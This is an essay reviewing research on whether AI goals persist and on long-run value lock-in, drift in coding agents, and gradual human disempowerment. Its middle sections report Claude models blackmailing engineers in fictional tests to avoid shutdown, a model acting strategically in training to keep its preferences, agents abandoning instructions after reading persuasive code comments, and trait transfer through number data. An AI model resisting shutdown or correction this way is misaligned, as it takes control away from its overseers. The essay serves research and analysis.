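The values a model learns in training can make some instructions harder for it to keep following than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) 12 programming tasks in random order, under an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction, for example, told the agent to export user records without anonymising them, so that the data would stay useful for training other models. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers also swapped the two values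 and ran every version ten times. The table shows the results with the comments present.

| Instruction favoured | Comments favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful data | Privacy | GPT-5 mini broke the instruction almost every time, though never without the comments; Haiku 4.5 also drifted heavily |
| Privacy | Useful data | Almost no violations by GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5, but Grok exported raw records |
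| Convenience | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the instruction more and more often |
| Security | Convenience | Little drift |
| Speed | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task; the other two rarely did |
| Security | Speed | Little drift |

Because the tasks came in random order, harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase over time. The more likely cause is the growing number of comments the agent had read. The direction of drift also differs between models. Only Grok abandoned privacy, and Saebo and colleagues suspect its developer gave it less safety training.

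In most of these results, an instruction gave way to a disposition from training, so they show persistence as much as drift. When Arike and colleagues wrote the emails from investors, they noticed that blunt demands to abandon the goal worked less well than messages that appealed to the model's training, such as one arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that gives up its emissions target to help pensioners has dropped its assigned goal, but it may still be acting on a trained disposition to be helpful. An assigned instruction is not a final goal in Bostrom's sense, and none of these experiments measures whether a final goal changes.

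Strong dispositions also give outsiders a way to manipulate an agent. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could stop an agent from following legitimate orders by inventing a security problem.

### Which training carries over to new situations

A model may resist training that would change its dispositions. In 2024, researchers found that a model could behave strategically during training to keep its existing preferences, although nobody had instructed it to. Anthropic later found a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Some of their reasoning closely followed Bostrom's argument. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterwards.

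*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of data, then tested how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

| Additional training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
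| About as many tokens, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |

Examples of the right behaviour in situations very like the tests helped only a little, but they worked much better when the AI in them also explained its reasons. The conversations in which the AI only gives advice were the most efficient, although the tests require it to act for itself. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

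The model's reasoning about being shut down also changed. In one example after the advice training, it considered blackmail but rejected it on the grounds that the company's leaders had a right to change direction, even if this conflicted with the model's goals. Bostrom's argument suggests that resistance to such changes comes from having goals at all. A fairly small amount of training can apparently weaken that resistance in current models, at least in tests of this sort.

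A good score on a familiar test is poor evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Training on the advice conversations improved results on separate audits, but training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lindsey reports that poor generalisation is common in alignment training, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour in only a narrow range of situations.

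Results are more encouraging for failures that are already well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This doesn't contradict Lindsey, because all ten failures could already be measured, while a model's character has to hold up in situations that nobody has listed.

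Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could go through identical alignment training and adopt different values because they had first learned from different documents about how they should behave. Someone who knew only about the alignment training could not have predicted the difference.

### Does a disposition survive later training?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. To test whether such effects last, they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefit of the documents persisted, and the models' behaviour kept improving.

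This is good evidence of persistence, but under favourable conditions, because the later training also aimed to make the models harmless. The bad behaviour that OpenAI trained into a model tended to disappear after training in reasoning, which had a different purpose, and a good disposition might fade in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. Over many rounds of development, a goal will probably be exposed to training unrelated to it, and sometimes to training that works against it.

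A disposition can also survive but apply only under certain conditions. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario named the AI Claude than when it used another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that under other names the model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pre-training, much of it from science fiction.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

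Developers use text from existing models to train new ones, so dispositions can pass from one model to the next, sometimes by design. Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4 to write its advice conversations because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the company was trying to remove. People can at least read and check such conversations.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that traits can also pass through data that look meaningless, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

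1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

An instruction to one model thus becomes a disposition of another, and no reader could find it in the data.

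Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Transfer was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Some animals never transferred, and nothing transferred in one of the model families they tried.

The effect also depended on the text that opened each conversation. Nief and colleagues used an opening line to tell the student that it was Qwen (its real name) or ChatGPT, or they left the line out. The table shows, for one LoRA size, how often the student's answers mentioned a wolf after it learned from a teacher that favored wolves.

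| Opening line in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no opening line | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The trait is strong only when the student had the same name in training and in the test. When the opening lines differ, the figures within each column are similar regardless of training, so they are probably little more than the rate at which the model mentions wolves anyway after the opening line used in the test.

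This makes goals less likely to pass unnoticed from model to model by this route, and it makes the route unreliable for secretly planting a trait. It is still unclear whether the same is true of the largest models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA was responsible there, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The experiment also tested a fondness for wolves, which is much simpler than a goal, and covered only one transfer from teacher to student.

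### Telling drift from adaptation

All the drift scores assume that researchers know what a faithful agent would do. In the simulated fund they knew, because they had sorted the stocks into suitable and unsuitable ones beforehand. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 240 documented testing practices, reports that agents in real use have to adapt and that no accepted criterion separates good adaptation from drift. It describes a military system that reorders priorities as a situation develops. The system might do this because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and its output could be the same in both cases.

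Some of the coding agents' violations are just as ambiguous. One of the strongest comments in the privacy experiment was a notice that outside auditors had found a critical problem and that exporting raw user data was banned immediately. A human programmer reading this might well stop exporting the data, and the employer might be grateful. Whether the agent drifted depends on whether its operators would have wanted it to trust the notice. Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the agent's code for a single setting, which can't show what the operators would have wanted.

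Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but Richard and colleagues describe them as early and not standardised. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in settings such as power grids, also identifies the lack of standard tests as a gap. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates incidents partly by examining a model's internal activity when it acted. Such evidence might help because it could in principle distinguish a changed goal from a new belief about the facts.

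Test results can also go out of date without a visible change in the system. An agent that keeps notes from week to week may behave differently as the notes accumulate, even though its weights and version number stay the same. Richard and colleagues therefore want test evidence to have an expiry date and systems to be measured again after deployment.

The experiments all covered far less time than founders might want a goal to survive. The longest run of the simulated fund covered 74 quarters, more than eighteen years of trading, but the agent had the same weights throughout, and nothing changed what "emissions" or "profit" meant. A real institution would replace its models many times in eighteen years. Researchers could begin to study the effect of these replacements by passing one goal through ten successive models, with unrelated training in between, and measuring it after every handover.

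## Would the causes of institutional change still act on AI?

Even if a goal passed intact through ten successive models, its survival would still depend on whoever chose to pass it on. Governments, companies and churches have lost or changed their purposes because enemies invaded, leaders died, inventions upset their plans, supporters rebelled or rivals outgrew them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that AGI could weaken or remove most of these causes. If this is right, the failure of past institutions to keep their purposes is only weak evidence about whether future ones will.

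### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in for one feature of the world at a time, such as its form of government. A feature becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still treating things like the weather as random. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition, as does the spread of independent colonies to different stars if it permanently prevents worldwide coordination.

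In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The two definitions differ when somebody could make a change but never will. Suppose an AI government has the legal power to amend its constitution, but its designers made it dislike amendments. To apply Ord's definition, we have to decide whether this government is able to change the constitution, whereas Finnveden and colleagues' definition requires only the probability that it will.

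As they admit, a drawback of their definition is that lock-in can include both a dictator's rash decision and the settled view of a society that has debated for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

### How reliable an institution would have to be

If an institution has the same chance q of failing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
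|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 2.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

The top row roughly matches the record of national constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than nineteen years, as would be expected if each had a constant 3.6 per cent risk of ending in any year. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk about 350,000 times lower.

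Some constitutions last far longer than average. The United States has kept its constitution since 1789. At an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, the chance of lasting that long is about one in 5,700, but the researchers' collection held only some 760 constitutions, according to the University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007). The risk must therefore differ a lot from one constitution to another. Ginsburg describes "a lot of infant mortality" among them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and treated ambitious heads of government as a main threat. Their book adds that good design can lower the risk substantially.

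That is encouraging for anyone designing an institution, but no historical record could show that a design is good enough. Even if the American constitution were a random example rather than the oldest survivor, 237 years without a failure would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 1.3 per cent. To show from experience alone that the yearly risk is below one in 10 million, we would need about 30 million years without a failure, added up over many similar institutions. Confidence in million-year stability therefore has to come from arguments about what makes institutions fail.

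A constitution can also outlast its original purposes. The American one at first protected slavery and now forbids it.

### Enemies and disasters

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

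AI alone removes none of this, since a state run by machines can be attacked like any other. The argument here depends entirely on a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues claim that a large enough part of the world could set one up if it wanted to, though they don't predict that this will happen. They consider the absence of a world government so far weak evidence against the possibility, because the technology for one is recent.

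Natural disasters would remain. Ord estimated the risk that nature will destroy civilisation for good at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, as the table shows, civilisation has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation could probably do better. It couldn't catch human diseases, and if an asteroid threw up enough dust to block the sun for several years, it could run on nuclear power. Some of its factories would still have to survive the disaster, because computers wear out.

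### Death and succession

When an authoritarian leader dies, the next one may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons before age matters. Ageing would then mainly limit the few regimes that have dealt with those other threats.

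Software doesn't age, and it has this advantage even if it dominates nobody. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained a close imitation of it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Leaders who did not want to live for ever could still design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could have the population designed to be loyal and might not need to spy on it. Even without a dictator, a society that designs its descendants to agree with it may stop improving morally, if moral views improve partly because new generations grow up with different ones.

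Designing a successor requires a reliable way to give it the intended goals. Developers don't have one yet, as the experiment with insecure code showed.

### New technology

Inventions can change which values succeed. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over the equality common among hunter-gatherers, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. AGI would probably make such surprises more frequent at first, but technological maturity would end them.

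For the period before maturity, the argument again relies on dominance. If one coalition is much stronger than everybody else and can make as many loyal AI workers as it likes, an invention would have to favour its opponents' values enormously for them to overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues mention an exception, in which the coalition depends on a less capable kind of AI because that AI's goals are more stable. The coalition would then have to stop everyone else from building more capable AI.

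### Rebellion

A government can fall because its own soldiers and officials turn against it or stand aside. Replacing them with AI systems that share the government's goal would prevent this, and a single country could do so without ruling the world. A government can also fall because rebels win even though its soldiers and officials stay loyal. Preventing that requires the government to be much more powerful than the population.

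Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person all the time. They estimated in 2022 that renting hardware at least about as powerful as a human brain cost $10 an hour, or $88,000 per person per year. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and even at the slowest rate, the yearly cost would fall to about $400 in thirty years. They doubt that an institution would need this much surveillance. It might only have to prevent weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorised departures into space, and it could still let people vote to change its policies.

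Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity. Conspirators against a human government have to win over its generals one by one, but if the soldiers are AIs that all run the same software, a single flaw might let an attacker turn the whole army against the government at once. Automation would therefore replace a familiar risk with one that has no historical record to estimate it from.

### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

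MacAskill thinks that the constant change of the past is poor evidence that change will continue. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. Besides long-lived minds and designed successors, MacAskill lists several ways in which the world could settle:

- A religious or political zealot might alter their own mind so that no evidence could ever change it.
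- Countries might sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them indefinitely, if each country could verify what the other's systems would do.
- Defending territory might become much easier than attacking it. Whoever first settled a star system could then keep it.

The last two could produce stability without a dominant institution. But a defensive advantage may not last. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

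An institution also doesn't need the means to last a million years when it takes power. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty periods that double in this way would total more than ten million years.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so their yearly risk roughly halves each time. But their chance of staying in power through all twenty periods is only 12 per cent, and it falls towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk per period also halves each time, starting from 10 per cent, their chance of staying in power never drops below 81 per cent. To reach escape velocity, leaders therefore have to make each period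 safer than the last, even though it is twice as long.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance, or spread, in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. If the value of the future were the number of heads in three coin tosses, seeing the result of one toss would remove a third of the variance. MacAskill therefore expects events this century to settle an important part of the long-run future but leave most of it open.

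The estimate is a personal judgement based partly on a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and partly on evidence that powerful people try to entrench their views. MacAskill's examples include Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned, and her successor Elizabeth I, who executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Although these examples are good evidence that rulers want lock-in, they do little to show that rulers can achieve it, since Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy within a few years.

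### Hanson's objection that immortal things still change

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, the economist Robin Hanson argued that an unlimited lifespan is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values long before they die. Software can last forever, but it "consistently rots", and its values often change too.

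The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because they consist of people, who learn, age and leave. In the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues think is feasible, AI systems would do those people's work, and the institution could check the systems against stored originals, which no firm or nation has been able to do with its people.

Hanson's point about software is harder to answer. An old program usually stops working because the devices and other programs around it have changed, even though every bit of it is intact. Its owner must then revise it or stop using it. A perfectly stored goal could become useless in the same way. An institution could avoid this by controlling its surroundings as well as its files, but it would need to be dominant to do so.

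Hanson doubts that any power will become dominant enough. The only plausible route he sees in MacAskill's book is a single AI that very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he is sceptical of such stories. In 2025, MacAskill gave a broader argument in which AI speeds up growth so much that a small lead for one country or alliance becomes decisive. This doesn't require a single runaway AI, but growth must accelerate too sharply for rivals to catch up by copying the leader.

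Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy is dangerous. MacAskill wants humanity to limit competition for a while and reflect carefully before making any permanent choice. Any central power strong enough to enforce this could also lock in its own values. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later.

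### Does competition select values?

Without a dominant institution, the values that last may be those that help their holders grow. The strategy-stealing assumption, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, contradicts this. Under this assumption, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants happy people can trade, fight and gather resources in the same ways, and they need to differ only when they spend them. Competition would then reward good strategy without favouring either goal.

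In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described several ways this assumption could fail. Some agents might refuse to lie or steal, and others might have to protect fragile human bodies. "Locust-like" agents, which only want to consume and expand, might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody who wanted those resources for something else would copy them.

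In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values keeps the resources it would have used to prevent drift. Suppose two groups of AI systems start out equal. The careless group grows by 5 per cent a year, and the careful one by 4.9 per cent because it uses some of its resources to check its successors. After a thousand years the careful group has 28 per cent of the total, and after ten thousand it has less than a hundredth of one per cent. The goals pursued in the world as a whole would then have changed, even if every careful system had kept its own goal perfectly.

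A good reply to this example is that nothing can grow by 5 per cent a year for a thousand years, because growth has to slow once all the available resources have owners. If defence is easy then, the careful group keeps what it has, and the careless group's advantage stops growing. The careless group may also lose more than it saves, since its successors could start fighting each other. The result depends on how many resources it takes to prevent drift and how long unowned resources last, and nobody knows either.

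Agreements can solve only some of these problems. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so they have a reason to negotiate a limit. Carlsmith points out that a locust has no such reason, because it likes what it is doing. Somebody would have to stop it by force or prevent anyone from creating it, which raises Hanson's worry about central power again.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. Millidge observes that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Competition also produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate and punish cheats beat individuals who don't. Societies of AI systems might develop similar values for the same reason.

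Millidge lists the conditions cooperation requires, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. AI could undermine several of them. A few systems might become far stronger than the rest, or systems might merge instead of trading. Millidge gives reasons to expect some kind of cooperation to reappear, but competition would still determine its form, so the founders' own goal might not last even if all the conditions hold.

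Hanson believes that human values have always changed mainly through competition and accident, and would keep changing without AI. Carlsmith, in an essay on Hanson's views, replies that if future values would horrify us even after full reflection, we have reason to want more control over them. Some past changes look more like corrections. Aristotle might have agreed that slavery is wrong if somebody could have explained why, and an institution that preserved his original opinion would have preserved a mistake.

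### Losing influence without a takeover

The causes of change can threaten an institution's goal, but they also give ordinary people power over the institution. A ruler who needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually end this dependence, and that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

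The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living human followers, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could spread an ideology that no human community could survive.

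Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments that insist on human decisions to lose out to those that don't. They think this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

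The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks humanity once steered history, but Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions which depend on people can't neglect them completely.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes a more detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Most people might lose their influence, but Davidson sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would, if honest AI advisers warn them in time. He guesses that a future in which the technical alignment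 problem is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

*Also very rough response*, apparently by Kulveit, responds that those who hold formal power may not keep real power. Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in it. AI systems might likewise serve a government department faithfully while the minister in charge only signs what they produce.

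Another commenter objected that the history of the English monarchy is closer to a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere than to a quiet loss of power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. Whatever caused the transfer of power, the customs service still shows that an institution can last for centuries while control of it passes to someone else.

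The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and start conflicts, sometimes before the feared event arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Widespread fear of losing control to AI could disrupt AI's spread long before AI can take control.

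Resistance of this kind makes a smooth slide less likely, but how strong it is depends on when it happens. Strikes are effective only while employers still need the workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI agents working alone. That would leave a period when many people still had economic leverage and could see where things were heading.

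People can also rely on AI without permanently losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A country whose tax system runs entirely on AI does not meet the second condition if its parliament can still change the system's instructions or replace the system. It comes closer to meeting that condition once no official understands the system and the country could not pay its bills for a month without it.
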